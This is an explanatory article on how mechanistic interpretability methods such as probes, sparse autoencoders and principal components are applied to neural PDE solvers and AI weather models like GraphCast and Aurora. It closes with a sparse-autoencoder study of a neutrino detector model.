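# How neural PDE solvers and weather models represent physics: what mechanistic interpretability has found

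## The models, the physics they predict and how their internal states are organised

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers a trained neural network computes internally to learn how it produces its output. They developed most of their methods on language models, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups applied these methods to networks that forecast the weather or simulate fluids. Such a network takes the current state of a physical system, as a long array of numbers, and returns the state a little later. Physicists have long known the equations for these systems, so researchers can look inside the network for quantities and relations they already understand, a reference point they lack for language.

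### From equations to learned maps

The equations are partial differential equations (PDEs). A PDE relates the rate at which a quantity changes in time to the way it varies in space. Dye in moving water is a simple case. If s is the concentration of the dye, u the velocity of the water and D the rate at which the dye spreads on its own, then

∂s/∂t = −u·∇s + DΔs

The left side is the rate of change at a fixed point. On the right, the first term is the dye that the current carries in or out, and the second smooths away peaks and hollows. The velocity of the water obeys equations of a similar shape, the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid:

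∂u/∂t = −u·∇u − ∇p + νΔu, with ∇·u = 0

Here p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it. The term u·∇u describes how the flow transports its own velocity. This term is the source of turbulence, and it is why people usually compute solutions numerically instead of deriving formulas for them.

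A numerical solver lays a grid over the region, estimates the slopes from differences between neighbouring points, and so obtains the right-hand side of the equation, call it G. It then moves the state forward by a short time Δt:

u(t + Δt) = u(t) + Δt · G(u(t))

and repeats. The step has to be short. In the simplest schemes the calculation blows up if the flow crosses more than about one grid cell per step. A wind of 50 m/s crosses a 28 km cell in a little over nine minutes, so six hours of weather would take about 40 steps. Forecasting centres use better schemes with longer steps, but they too work by evaluating the equations again and again. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, put its cost at about an hour on an 11,664-core cluster for ten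 days of weather.

A neural PDE solver replaces this stepping with a learned map. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, takes the atmosphere's current state and its state six hours earlier, and returns the state six hours ahead in one evaluation. Feeding each output back in as the next input is called a rollout, and 40 evaluations produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

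Neural solvers learn physics from different sources. A physics-informed network learns from the equation itself, because its loss, the number that training reduces, includes a penalty for how far the network's output is from satisfying the PDE. Neural operators learn from solved examples. They map a whole function, such as an initial temperature field, to the solution, and their design allows the same weights to be used on different grids. Graph surrogates also learn from examples, but they represent the system as points joined by edges, much like the mesh of an engineering simulation. Pretrained models such as Walrus, from the Polymathic AI collaboration, train on many physical systems at once and are meant to be reused on new ones.

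GraphCast and the other weather models in this field learn from data alone. Leaving aside the weights for altitude, variable and grid-cell area, GraphCast's loss is the average of

(forecast value − recorded value)²

over all places, variables and forecast steps. Aurora, a larger model from Microsoft Research, uses the absolute difference in its pretraining. Neither loss contains a term from the equations of motion.

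The recorded values come mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. Lam and colleagues developed GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017. Aurora was pretrained on more than a million hours of data, including forecasts, climate simulations and reanalyses. ERA5 combines observations with a physical weather model, so its fields already follow the main laws of atmospheric motion fairly closely. A network can therefore learn physical regularities from them without having any equations built into it.

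These networks forecast well, but nothing in their design requires them to use known physics, which raises the question of what they compute. GraphCast had lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, report that Aurora did so on 92% of its targets. Yet MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, point out that such models offer few guarantees of obeying physical laws. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, leading systems predict storm tracks well but can struggle with the storms' physical structure, especially wind patterns. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, propose a framework for evaluating physical consistency, but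 a model may produce a physically consistent forecast in more than one way. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, suggest that the models might interpolate between situations in their training data, implicitly solve the known equations, or encode a new representation of physics. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, pursue the last possibility, asking whether the models solve physical equations other than the conventional ones.

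### Encoder, processor, decoder

GraphCast, Aurora, Walrus and a smaller weather model called ArchesWeather have the same overall structure. An encoder turns the physical fields into a latent state, a processor changes that state in many small updates, and a decoder turns the result back into physical fields.

GraphCast's input grid has 1,038,240 points a quarter of a degree apart. Each point holds 227 weather values: five at the surface, and six (temperature, humidity, geopotential and three components of wind) at each of 37 pressure levels. The encoder maps these values onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe, with a vector of 512 numbers at each node. There are about 25 grid points per node, so each vector has to summarise some 5,750 weather values, or twice as many counting the earlier input state. This compression is possible because neighbouring values are very similar,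 but the vector is too small to give every property of the weather its own number.

The processor then runs 16 blocks. In each block, a small network computes a message for every mesh edge from the vectors of the two nodes it joins. Every node adds up the messages that reach it, and another small network turns the sum into a change to the node's vector. The designers built the mesh by dividing the faces of an icosahedron six times and kept the edges from every stage. Some edges join nodes about 110 km apart and others span roughly 7,000 km, so a single block can carry information across a continent.

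All four models use the same rule for the update. If X(i) is the latent state after i blocks and F_i is the function that the next block has learned, then

X(i+1) = X(i) + F_i(X(i))

Each block adds an increment to the state, so the final state is the encoder's output plus the sum of all the increments. Much of the research on these models depends on this additive structure, which lets an investigator read the state after any block, or add a vector to it and see how the forecast changes. Beylich and colleagues, for instance, pass early states to the decoder to see what forecast they already contain, a method they call intermediate decoding.

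The rule also looks very much like the numerical step above, with F in place of Δt · G. In slides also titled *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues imagine adding more blocks with smaller increments until the network becomes a set of coupled differential equations in a "time-like variable" that measures depth. But depth in the network need not correspond to time in the atmosphere. Training compares only GraphCast's decoded output with the data, so the state after the eighth of its 16 blocks does not have to describe the weather three hours into the six-hour interval.

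In the last step, GraphCast's decoder computes 227 numbers for each grid point from the three mesh nodes around it, and the model adds them to the most recent weather state. The network therefore predicts a change, and an output of zero means the weather stays the same. ArchesWeather also predicts a change, as does Walrus (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025, *Physics Steering*). Aurora instead predicts the full new state.

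Aurora and ArchesWeather are transformers. Aurora's encoder cuts each map into patches of four by four grid points and condenses any number of pressure levels into three latent levels, plus one for the surface. In each block, attention updates the vector at each patch with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other patches in the same window, with weights that depend on the content. The windows shift by half their width in every other block, so information gradually crosses their borders. Bodnar and colleagues compare this to the local computations of numerical integration. The two are similar in which places exchange information, but this doesn't show what the network computes from that information.

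Unlike GraphCast, both transformers change resolution within the network. Aurora's 48 blocks fall into six stages. The network halves its horizontal resolution twice and then restores it, while its vectors grow from 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrink again. Skip connections carry the output of early stages directly to late ones. A vector from block 5 may differ in length from one from block 25 and cover a different area, so the two cannot simply be compared.

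Walrus has 40 blocks, each with one attention layer across space and one across time. The time layer uses only present and earlier snapshots. For two-dimensional problems, Walrus works on 32 by 32 tokens, which are equivalent to Aurora's patches. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, describe its training set as nineteen physical scenarios, from astrophysics and plasma physics to acoustics and classical fluids. Most of the data come from The Well, a public collection of 15 terabytes of numerical simulations. The Well's shear-flow simulations, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, have become the main test case for interpretability work on Walrus. Each runs for 200 time steps on a grid of 256 by 512 points, and a conventional solver produced all of them from the Navier–Stokes equations given above. The exact equations behind Walrus's training data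 are therefore known, which is not true of the real atmosphere.

| Model | Parameters | Processor blocks | Forecast step | Latent state | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 36.7 million | 16 | 6 hours | 512 numbers at each of 40,962 mesh nodes | ERA5 |
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | 48 | 6 hours | 512 to 2,048 numbers per position, on 4 vertical levels | reanalyses, analyses, forecasts, climate simulations |
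| ArchesWeather-M | 89 million | 32 | 24 hours | 192 to 384 numbers per position, on 8 vertical levels | ERA5 |
| Walrus | 1.3 billion | 40 | one snapshot of the simulation | 32 × 32 tokens for two-dimensional flows | 19 kinds of simulation, mostly from The Well |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation each model took to train. Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast, yet Beylich and colleagues estimate that GraphCast took roughly 30% more computation. ArchesWeather, whose grid is six times coarser, took about a hundredth as much as either.

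### The physical quantities

Interpretability studies look for a handful of quantities again and again. Vorticity measures how strongly a fluid spins at a point. In two dimensions, with velocity components u_x and u_y, it is

ω = ∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y

When water turns like a solid disc, its vorticity is twice its rate of rotation. But a flow can have strong vorticity without containing a vortex. Two layers that slide smoothly past each other have strong vorticity along their boundary but form no eddy. A claim that a network represents "vorticity" may refer to either the quantity at each point or a vortex.

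Enstrophy is the integral of the squared vorticity, ω², over the whole region of a flow. It grows as the flow develops sharp gradients and falls as viscosity smooths them. Because it is a single number at each moment, researchers can easily compare it with the activity of a network component over time, but it contains no information about where in the region the vorticity is.

The Reynolds number compares a fluid's tendency to keep moving with the friction that slows it. Flow is smooth when the number is low, and instabilities can grow into eddies when it is high. The Schmidt number is the viscosity ν divided by the dye's diffusivity D. In The Well's units, the viscosity is one over the Reynolds number, so a simulation with a Reynolds number of 10,000 and a Schmidt number of 0.2 has ν = 0.0001 and D = 0.0005. In that simulation, dye spreads five times as readily as momentum, so its outlines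 blur quickly even where the velocity field stays sharp.

In the atmosphere the most useful reference points are balances, cases where two large forces nearly cancel. Hydrostatic balance is the vertical one. The pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above, which gives

∂p/∂z = −ρg

with ρ the density of the air and g the acceleration of gravity. Warm air is less dense, so a warm layer between two given pressures is thicker than a cold one. Between 1000 and 500 hPa, air with a mean temperature of 260 K fills a layer about 5,270 m deep, and each further degree adds about 20 m. This provides a test for a weather model. GraphCast outputs temperature and geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface times g) as separate numbers, and no term in its loss ties them together. If they agree, the network has learned the agreement from data.

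Geostrophic balance is the horizontal counterpart. Air starts to move from high pressure towards low, the rotation of the Earth deflects it, and away from the equator it ends up flowing along the lines of equal pressure with the two effects roughly cancelling. On a surface of constant pressure with height Z, the speed of the wind is

V = (g/f) × (slope of Z)

where f, the Coriolis parameter, grows with latitude and is about 0.0001 per second at 43 degrees. Suppose that the height falls by 100 m over 1,000 km. The slope is 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001, and the wind is (9.8/0.0001) × 0.0001, or about 10 m/s.

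The real wind differs somewhat from this value, and meteorologists call the difference the ageostrophic wind. Beylich and colleagues measure imbalance as the average size of the ageostrophic wind divided by that of the geostrophic wind. In the example, an actual wind of 11 m/s in the same direction would give a ratio of about 0.1. Their measure excludes latitudes within 20 degrees of the equator, where f approaches zero and the formula breaks down. We should not expect the balance to hold for small systems such as thunderstorms either, so a model whose small-scale winds are slightly out of balance may be right.

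### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to look for such quantities inside a network is to examine each number in its latent vectors separately. These numbers are called neurons or channels. MacMillan and Ouellette tried this with GraphCast, whose latent vectors have 512 neurons. They trained small classifiers to detect tropical cyclones from one neuron at a time in the middle of the processor. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cyclones found. The best neuron scored 0.01, while the best single combination of neurons found by a sparse autoencoder scored 0.48. Information about cyclones was therefore present at that depth, but no single neuron held it in usable form.

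The usual explanation is that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated properties. This need not lose information. In a latent state of only two neurons, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) could represent a cyclone and (0.8, −0.6) sea ice. The first neuron is positive for both, so its value alone cannot distinguish them. But the two vectors are at right angles, so multiplying the state by (0.6, 0.8) entry by entry and adding the results gives the exact strength of the cyclone, regardless of the sea ice.

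In two dimensions, a third property would have no perpendicular direction left, so its direction would have to overlap with the others. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes some confusion between properties, but this is tolerable as long as only a few of them are present at any one place. A 512-dimensional space also has far more than 512 nearly perpendicular directions. GraphCast has to represent a lot in each node, so we would expect it to use superposition.

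Another reason to distrust individual neurons is that the axes of the latent space have no special status, as Beylich and colleagues stress. A later block multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would, in principle, leave the forecast unchanged. In their maps of single channels, the spatial pattern often changes abruptly from one depth to another, but most of that change disappears after a suitable change of coordinates.

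If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the natural candidate. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a property as a direction in its latent space, and the strength of the property as the distance along it. In symbols, the vector v at one place and time is approximately

v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …

where b is a constant offset, the w's are fixed directions and the α's say how much of each property is present, with most of them zero. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all lean on this picture to some degree.

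The idea that a network represents each property as a single direction is a hypothesis, and it is too simple for some physics. Time of day, for example, is cyclic, so 23:59 and 00:01 are close together, which a single direction cannot express. GraphCast therefore takes local time as two inputs, a sine and a cosine, and a network would likewise need at least two directions to represent it internally. It is also less clear than in language what the properties should be. Fear and colleagues observe that text is already organised by human concepts, whereas a model trained on numerical simulations can only arrive at concepts by inferring the rules behind the numbers, so they see less reason to expect in advance that its internal representations will match ours. A direction may represent one property cleanly even if physicists have no name for that property.

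## What it means to represent a physical quantity, and what a probe can show

Researchers often report that a weather model "represents" a season, a storm or a temperature, but they use the word for very different findings. Some machine-learning papers call any internal state of a network a representation, while others reserve the term for information that the network has been shown to use in its computations.

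### Four claims about a network and a quantity

Take vorticity. A researcher who says that a network represents it could be making any of these claims:

1. A simple formula applied to the latent state returns the vorticity.
2. The latent space has a direction, or feature, that responds to vorticity and to little else.
3. The forecast depends on the vorticity in the latent state, so changing it there changes the forecast.
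4. We know which components compute the vorticity, what they compute it from and what later blocks do with it.

The evidence gets harder to obtain from one claim to the next. Showing that a quantity is readable takes only a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from the latent state. To find features, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette found features for tropical cyclones and sea ice in GraphCast this way. Showing dependence requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a direction to the latent state during a forecast. Identifying the computation requires an account of the components that passes tests such as causal abstraction, in which changes to the network must have the same effects as matching changes to the proposed algorithm.

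The claims do not strictly build on one another. A forecast can depend on vorticity even if the network spreads vorticity over hundreds of directions rather than representing it with a single feature, and a quantity can have a clean feature that has no effect on the output.

### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out to make claims of this kind testable for language models. She cuts the network at some depth. The earlier layers turn an input s into an internal state h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. The internal states represent a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular, if they meet three criteria:

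- Information: the states carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state can, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. To test for information, an investigator checks whether a probe can predict Z from h(s) on new examples. To test for use, the investigator alters h(s) so that probes become less certain about Z, while the predictions of probes for every other property stay the same. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, the investigator takes a case that the network got wrong and alters h(s) so that the probes' predictions move towards the true value of Z. If the output improves, h(s) had misrepresented Z.

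That last test would be valuable for weather models. Suppose a forecast puts a storm's centre 200 km too far north. If the latent state after an early block already contains this error, moving the centre south in that state should improve the forecast. No such correction will help if the early state has the centre right and a later block introduces the error.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Harding's counterpart |
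|---|---|---|
| The quantity is readable | a successful probe, with controls | Information |
| It has a feature of its own | a direction that responds to it and to little else | none |
| The output depends on it | a change to the latent state that changes the output | Use |
| We know how the network computes and uses it | a tested account of the components | none, though showing use is a start |

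Harding gives two reasons why the test for use is difficult to apply to language models. First, nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so the investigator must reduce what can be extracted by every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She considers it an open problem which probes qualify. Second, the same internal state carries many properties. An edit meant to remove the number of a noun may also disrupt information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and the investigator would then attribute the drop in performance to the wrong property.

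Physics adds another difficulty because some quantities are functions of others. Vorticity is computed from differences between neighbouring velocities, so it can't change unless some of the velocities do. Suppose a network stores a copy of the vorticity alongside the velocities. If an investigator erases only the copy, a probe can still recover the vorticity from the velocities. If the investigator changes the velocities as well, the edit disturbs other properties. Harding expects researchers to relax her conditions in practice. Researchers studying fluids have to, and they should report which quantities they held fixed.

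Her criteria are also open to philosophical objections. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general, so they explain less. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. The first objection has some force for weather models, since we would like to say that GraphCast represents humidity without adding "for the purpose of predicting wind". But the criterion of use separates information that matters to a forecast from information that is merely present, which a probe cannot do. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that probing in general relies on the correlation between internal activity and the state of the world, whatever role that activity plays later.

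The same work notes that an ordinary probe finds a concept, such as "cat", and not a whole proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat". Similarly, in forecasting, a probe may find "strong wind" at a mesh node without showing whether the state contains the wind now or six hours from now. Present and future winds are usually similar, so a probe trained on present winds could succeed on a state that contains only predicted ones.

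### Three hypotheses about what weather models learn

The distinction between reading and use matters for the three possibilities that Beylich and colleagues raise: statistical interpolation, an implicit solution of the known equations, or a new representation of physics. They don't say what each implies for the latent state, but we can work out much of it.

If a model interpolates, its latent state should mainly encode which past situations the present one resembles. Similar weather patterns would lie close together in latent space. Physical relations, such as the one between wind and the slope of a pressure surface, would hold less well where training data are sparse. An edit that pushed the latent state beyond the range of past weather would produce poor forecasts, because the model would have no neighbouring cases to interpolate from.

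There is some behavioural evidence for this view. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the conventional model HRES does better than AI models on events that have no precedent in the record. This doesn't settle the matter, because the AI models could be interpolating, or they could have learned an approximation of the equations that becomes inaccurate outside ordinary weather.

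If a model solves the known equations, its latent state at some depth should contain the terms of those equations. One example is −u·∇T, the rate at which the wind changes the temperature at a place by carrying in warmer or colder air. The product of wind and temperature gradient is not in any input channel, so the model would have to compute it. Later blocks should combine such terms in the right proportions. The relations between quantities should also hold in unfamiliar conditions. For instance, if an investigator doubled the slope of a pressure surface in the latent state, the geostrophic wind in the forecast should double too, even if the new slope is steeper than any in the training data.

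Selz and Craig (2026) report evidence against a strict form of this hypothesis. They tested AI weather models for the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. None reproduced it in a physically consistent way. Some showed neither accelerated growth of the initial disturbance nor any sign of a fundamental limit. Others showed both, but only because of numerical noise. A faithful, fine-grained solution of the equations would have the effect, but a network that solved a smoothed version without the smallest scales might not.

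Craig and colleagues have given the idea of a new representation its most definite form. They treat the latent vector at each mesh node as the position of a particle in latent space, which each processor block moves a little. Their hypothesis is that the particles move towards the minimum of a learned "free energy", which their slides write as

F = ∫∫ W(X, X′) dα dα′ + ∫ V(X) dα + ∫ α log α dα

where α describes how the particles are distributed. The function W assigns a cost to each pair of positions, V assigns a cost to each single position, and the last term is lowest when the particles spread out. If this is right, F should fall from one block to the next, and the moves should become smaller as the particles approach the minimum. Different models should also agree about which places on the globe are alike.

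The argument for the free energy assumes that training favours a direct path from the initial state to the final one, a step that Craig and colleagues call "not rigorous". They also leave open what the latent coordinates mean and how F depends on them. The hypothesis therefore does not yet specify a quantity that anyone could train a probe to find.

Under all three hypotheses, a probe should find wind, temperature and humidity in the latent state. A model that interpolates needs them to identify similar situations, and any model's decoder needs information about them to output them. Finding a familiar quantity is therefore weak evidence for any of the three. The useful tests look for quantities that the network has to construct and measure how changing them affects the forecast.

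### Linear probes and their controls

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a latent vector v by a fixed weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

predicted value = w·v + b

For a yes-or-no property such as land or sea, researchers usually pass this sum through a curve that turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

The probe is a logistic regression on the weather model's latent state, with weights w and bias b. The researcher fits only w and b, using examples with known answers, and leaves the weather model unchanged. The vector w then gives a direction in latent space, which links probing to the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful probe might compute the quantity on its own from almost any input.

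A probe's score gives a minimum for the information in the latent state. In information theory, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before looking at anything, and H(Z|h) is what remains after seeing the state h. The information that h carries about Z is the difference, and Harding points out that a probe's average loss can never be lower than H(Z|h). So

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

Land covers about 29% of the Earth, so the initial uncertainty about whether a random place is land is 0.87 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.10 bits on new examples would show that the latent state holds at least 0.77 bits of information about whether a place is land.

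The network computes its latent state from its input, so I(Z; h) can't exceed the information about Z in the input. Processing can only change how easy that information is to extract. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the model. A high score alone is therefore very little evidence of what training did, and three controls help to interpret it.

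The raw-input baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the input weather fields. If it scores as well as the probe on the latent state, the encoder has preserved the quantity without making it easier to decode. A fair baseline has to receive all the input values that feed into the latent vector, including those from surrounding grid points.

The random-weights control repeats the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. An untrained encoder mixes its inputs at random, but this doesn't necessarily destroy information, and a linear probe can often undo the mixing. So only the part of the trained network's score that exceeds the control's score is a sign of learning.

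Held-out regimes are conditions that the researcher keeps out of the probe's training set. For weather, it is better to train the probe on some regions or seasons and test it on others than to set aside random examples. The air at one grid point closely resembles the air 28 km away and the air six hours later, so a random split puts near-copies of the test cases into the training set. Testing on new regions or seasons also catches probes that rely on a stand-in, such as latitude for temperature.

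### Vorticity as a hard case

Vorticity shows why these controls matter. On a grid with spacing Δ, the derivatives in its definition become differences between neighbours:

ω(i, j) ≈ [u_y(i+1, j) − u_y(i−1, j)] / 2Δ − [u_x(i, j+1) − u_x(i, j−1)] / 2Δ

Suppose neighbouring grid points are 28 km apart, the northward wind is 5.6 m/s stronger at a point's eastern neighbour than at its western one, and the eastward wind is 2.8 m/s weaker at its northern neighbour than at its southern one. The vorticity at that point is then 5.6/56,000 + 2.8/56,000, or 0.00015 per second. This calculation is a weighted sum of four velocities, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so one trained on the raw velocities would find those four weights and score almost perfectly without any weather model.

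An untrained encoder would hardly get in the way. Suppose that an encoder takes the 32 velocity values in a patch of four by four points, call them x, and multiplies them by a random matrix E to produce a latent vector v = Ex of 512 numbers. A random matrix of this shape almost certainly has an inverse E⁺ that recovers x from v. If a holds the weights in the vorticity formula, then

ω = a·x = a·(E⁺v) = (aE⁺)·v

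and the last expression is again a linear probe. A researcher could therefore read vorticity from a network that has never seen any weather. Real encoders also mix in other variables and apply nonlinear steps, so the recovery would be less exact, but the example shows that a high score need not come from training.

A careless baseline can make a network appear to have learned vorticity when it has only collected neighbouring velocities in one place. Vorticity depends on differences in velocity between points, so a raw-input probe that receives the velocity at a single point will fail. A probe on the latent vector will succeed because that vector summarises many points.

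Probing for vorticity is still useful, because a failed probe would show that the encoder had discarded the fine detail of the wind field. Researchers can also choose harder targets, such as the transport of vorticity by the flow, −u·∇ω. This term multiplies velocity by the gradient of vorticity, so no linear probe can compute it from the raw fields. They would still need the random-weights control, because random nonlinear layers compute some products by chance.

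Testing a probe in the other hemisphere would help to distinguish a representation of vorticity from one of vortices. Cyclones rotate anticlockwise in the north and clockwise in the south, so their vorticity has opposite signs. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect cyclones in the northern hemisphere only. The probe should fail in the south if it relies on signed vorticity, but should still work there if it relies on a direction that represents cyclones in general.

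### Probes and principal components in Aurora

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained logistic probes on the output of Aurora's encoder, before any processor block. They looked for land, for extreme heat in Europe and for atmospheric instability. For heat, they marked the places where the temperature two metres above the ground exceeded various percentiles of the local climate. For instability they used the K-index, a rough guide to the likelihood of thunderstorms:

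K = (T850 − T500) + Td850 − (T700 − Td700)

Here T is temperature, Td is the dew point (the temperature at which the air would become saturated), and the numbers are pressure levels in hPa. The index is high when temperature falls quickly with height and the lower air is moist.

| Property | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or sea | 99.89 | 99.73 | 99.76 |
| Heat, 75th percentile | 95.71 | 96.28 | 95.12 |
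| Heat, 90th percentile | 97.19 | 93.50 | 91.52 |
| Heat, 95th percentile | 97.76 | 89.76 | 88.37 |
| Heat, 99th percentile | 98.99 | 89.19 | 79.51 |
| Instability, K threshold 20 | 98.83 | 98.31 | 98.18 |
| Instability, K threshold 35 | 99.27 | 93.60 | 92.07 |

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Both matter more than accuracy for rare events. The figures for the 99th percentile imply that about 3.4% of the examples were positive, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been about 96.6% accurate without finding any of the cases. The real probe found four in five of them.

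The choice of properties limits what the probes can show, because Aurora receives the land-sea mask and the two-metre temperature as inputs, and the K-index can be computed from the temperature and humidity of a single column of air. Richards and Balan report no raw-input baseline, random-weights control or held-out test set. Their data cover two and a half days in July 2024, in ten steps six hours apart, so every stretch of coastline appears ten times. They show that Aurora's encoder keeps this information in a form that a linear probe can read. This is a useful check on the encoder, but the conclusion that Aurora "learns physically consistent features" needs the missing controls.

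They also conclude that the model "heavily relies" on the distinction between land and sea. Their evidence is a correlation of 98% between two numbers, a concept score s, which is the position of each latent vector along the probe's direction, and the probability p that the probe assigns. But the probe calculates p from s:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(‖w‖s + b))

The two rise together by construction, whatever Aurora does. This comparison doesn't use Aurora's forecast, so it cannot show that the forecast depends on the distinction. The lower recall for rare heat also describes the probe, because a logistic probe trained on few positive examples will tend to miss cases even if the latent state marks them clearly.

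In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) looked for whatever structure dominates Aurora's latent states. They ran a small version of the model on weather from 2005 and took the latent state at the middle of the network, where the resolution is lowest. For each point in time, they summarised the United States region by the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of every latent channel. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these summary vectors vary most.

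The first component accounted for 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer. It barely changed when Kasteleyn and Lucic redrew the sample 1,000 times. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, where 1 means identical. Storms did not form a separate cluster. Days with winds of at least 24 m/s were mixed in with days with winds below 15 m/s, and the two groups overlapped even along the line joining their averages.

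Neither result is strong evidence of what Aurora has learned. Summer and winter differ strongly in the raw temperature fields, and Aurora also receives the date, so the same analysis of the input would very likely put the seasons first too. The absence of a storm cluster is just as hard to interpret. Principal components are ranked by variance, so a direction that carries information about storms can rank low, and averaging over the whole country dilutes a storm that covers a small part of it. Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that their sample of 17 storm days and 30 calm days was small, and that defining storms by wind speed alone does not distinguish a gust from a rotating system.

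Their second experiment comes closer to testing dependence. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network to score each input value's contribution to the output, to a forecast of the Great Storm of 1987. The highest scores lay around the storm's centre and fronts. Masking the highest-scoring 1% of input pixels over the North Atlantic distorted the pressure forecast for Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random pixels, so the forecast depends more on those pixels than on average ones. Almost any forecasting method would pass this test, though, because a storm affects Europe's pressure more than random patches of ocean do. A harder test would compare the result with masking other pixels near the storm, or other areas of strong wind. Because the mask acts on the input, the experiment also does not identify any quantity inside the network on which the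 forecast depends.

### Directions in GraphCast's latent space

Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, built an open-source program for exploring GraphCast in a similar way. The user draws a circle on a map around a weather feature. The program finds the principal components of the latent vectors inside the circle and maps them over the whole globe. It can also take one mesh node and use cosine similarity to show which other places have similar latent vectors.

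In one case, the circle surrounded a trough of low pressure over North America in March 2016. After the last processor block, the first component had a pair of patches at each trough in the northern mid-latitudes, negative to the west and positive to the east. A day later, the trough south of Greenland had moved east, and its pair of patches had moved with it. In a second case, the circle was over the Sahel, and the first component closely followed humidity near the ground, including a swirl of moist air over the Atlantic. Cosine similarity worked less well. It gave no clear pattern for the North American trough but picked out mid-latitude waves from a different starting region.

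Tempest and colleagues present these as possible connections for others to test, and they don't measure how closely the maps agree. The pairs of patches may simply reflect the changes GraphCast predicts, since the height of the pressure surface falls ahead of an eastward-moving trough and rises behind it. The decoder turns the state after the last block directly into the forecast, so that state has to contain this change. Researchers who probe late blocks should therefore compare their results with the model's output as well as its input.

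Two of the 512 channels, 360 and 464, contributed strongly to both the trough and humidity components. Tempest and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a physical link between moisture and mid-latitude waves, or that the neurons may simply be polysemantic. Principal component analysis cannot distinguish these explanations because it shows which channels vary together, not how the model later uses them.

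### Information that the output does not use

A particle physics study shows how much the information a probe can read from a model can differ from the information the model uses. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) examines PolarBERT, a transformer that works on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Neutrinos occasionally produce flashes of light in the ice, and the model estimates the direction each neutrino came from. It condenses each event into a vector of 256 numbers, and a small final network, the direction head, computes the direction from that vector. The test is unusually clean because information can reach the output only through this vector.

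They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these vectors. Most features matched nothing they could name. One responded to bright, clean events, in which the detector had recorded a lot of light and little of it was likely to be noise. They tested this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). The feature's AUROC was 0.91 on held-out events, and still 0.79 when they compared only events with similar brightness, number of pulses and direction. Similar features appeared in all four autoencoders they trained from different random starts.

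Then they removed the feature. The error in the predicted direction rose by 0.034 degrees, about the same as the 0.024 degrees from removing unrelated features that were active equally often. For scale, replacing the whole vector with its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. Adding the feature to events that lacked it had no effect either. The network might have kept copies of the information in other features, so they also removed a family of 194 features that are more active on cleaner events. The error again barely changed in three of the four autoencoders. In the fourth, the direction shifted by about 10 degrees. They attribute this to a feature that happened to be essential for reconstructing the whole vector.

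Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues next trained a second small network on the same vectors to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-clean feature now multiplied the sum of the predicted error and one degree by about 1.36, and removing the family of 194 multiplied it by about 2.2. The effect held in all four autoencoders. It makes physical sense because dim and noisy events are harder to reconstruct, and the researchers treat it as a check that their method can detect when a network uses a feature.

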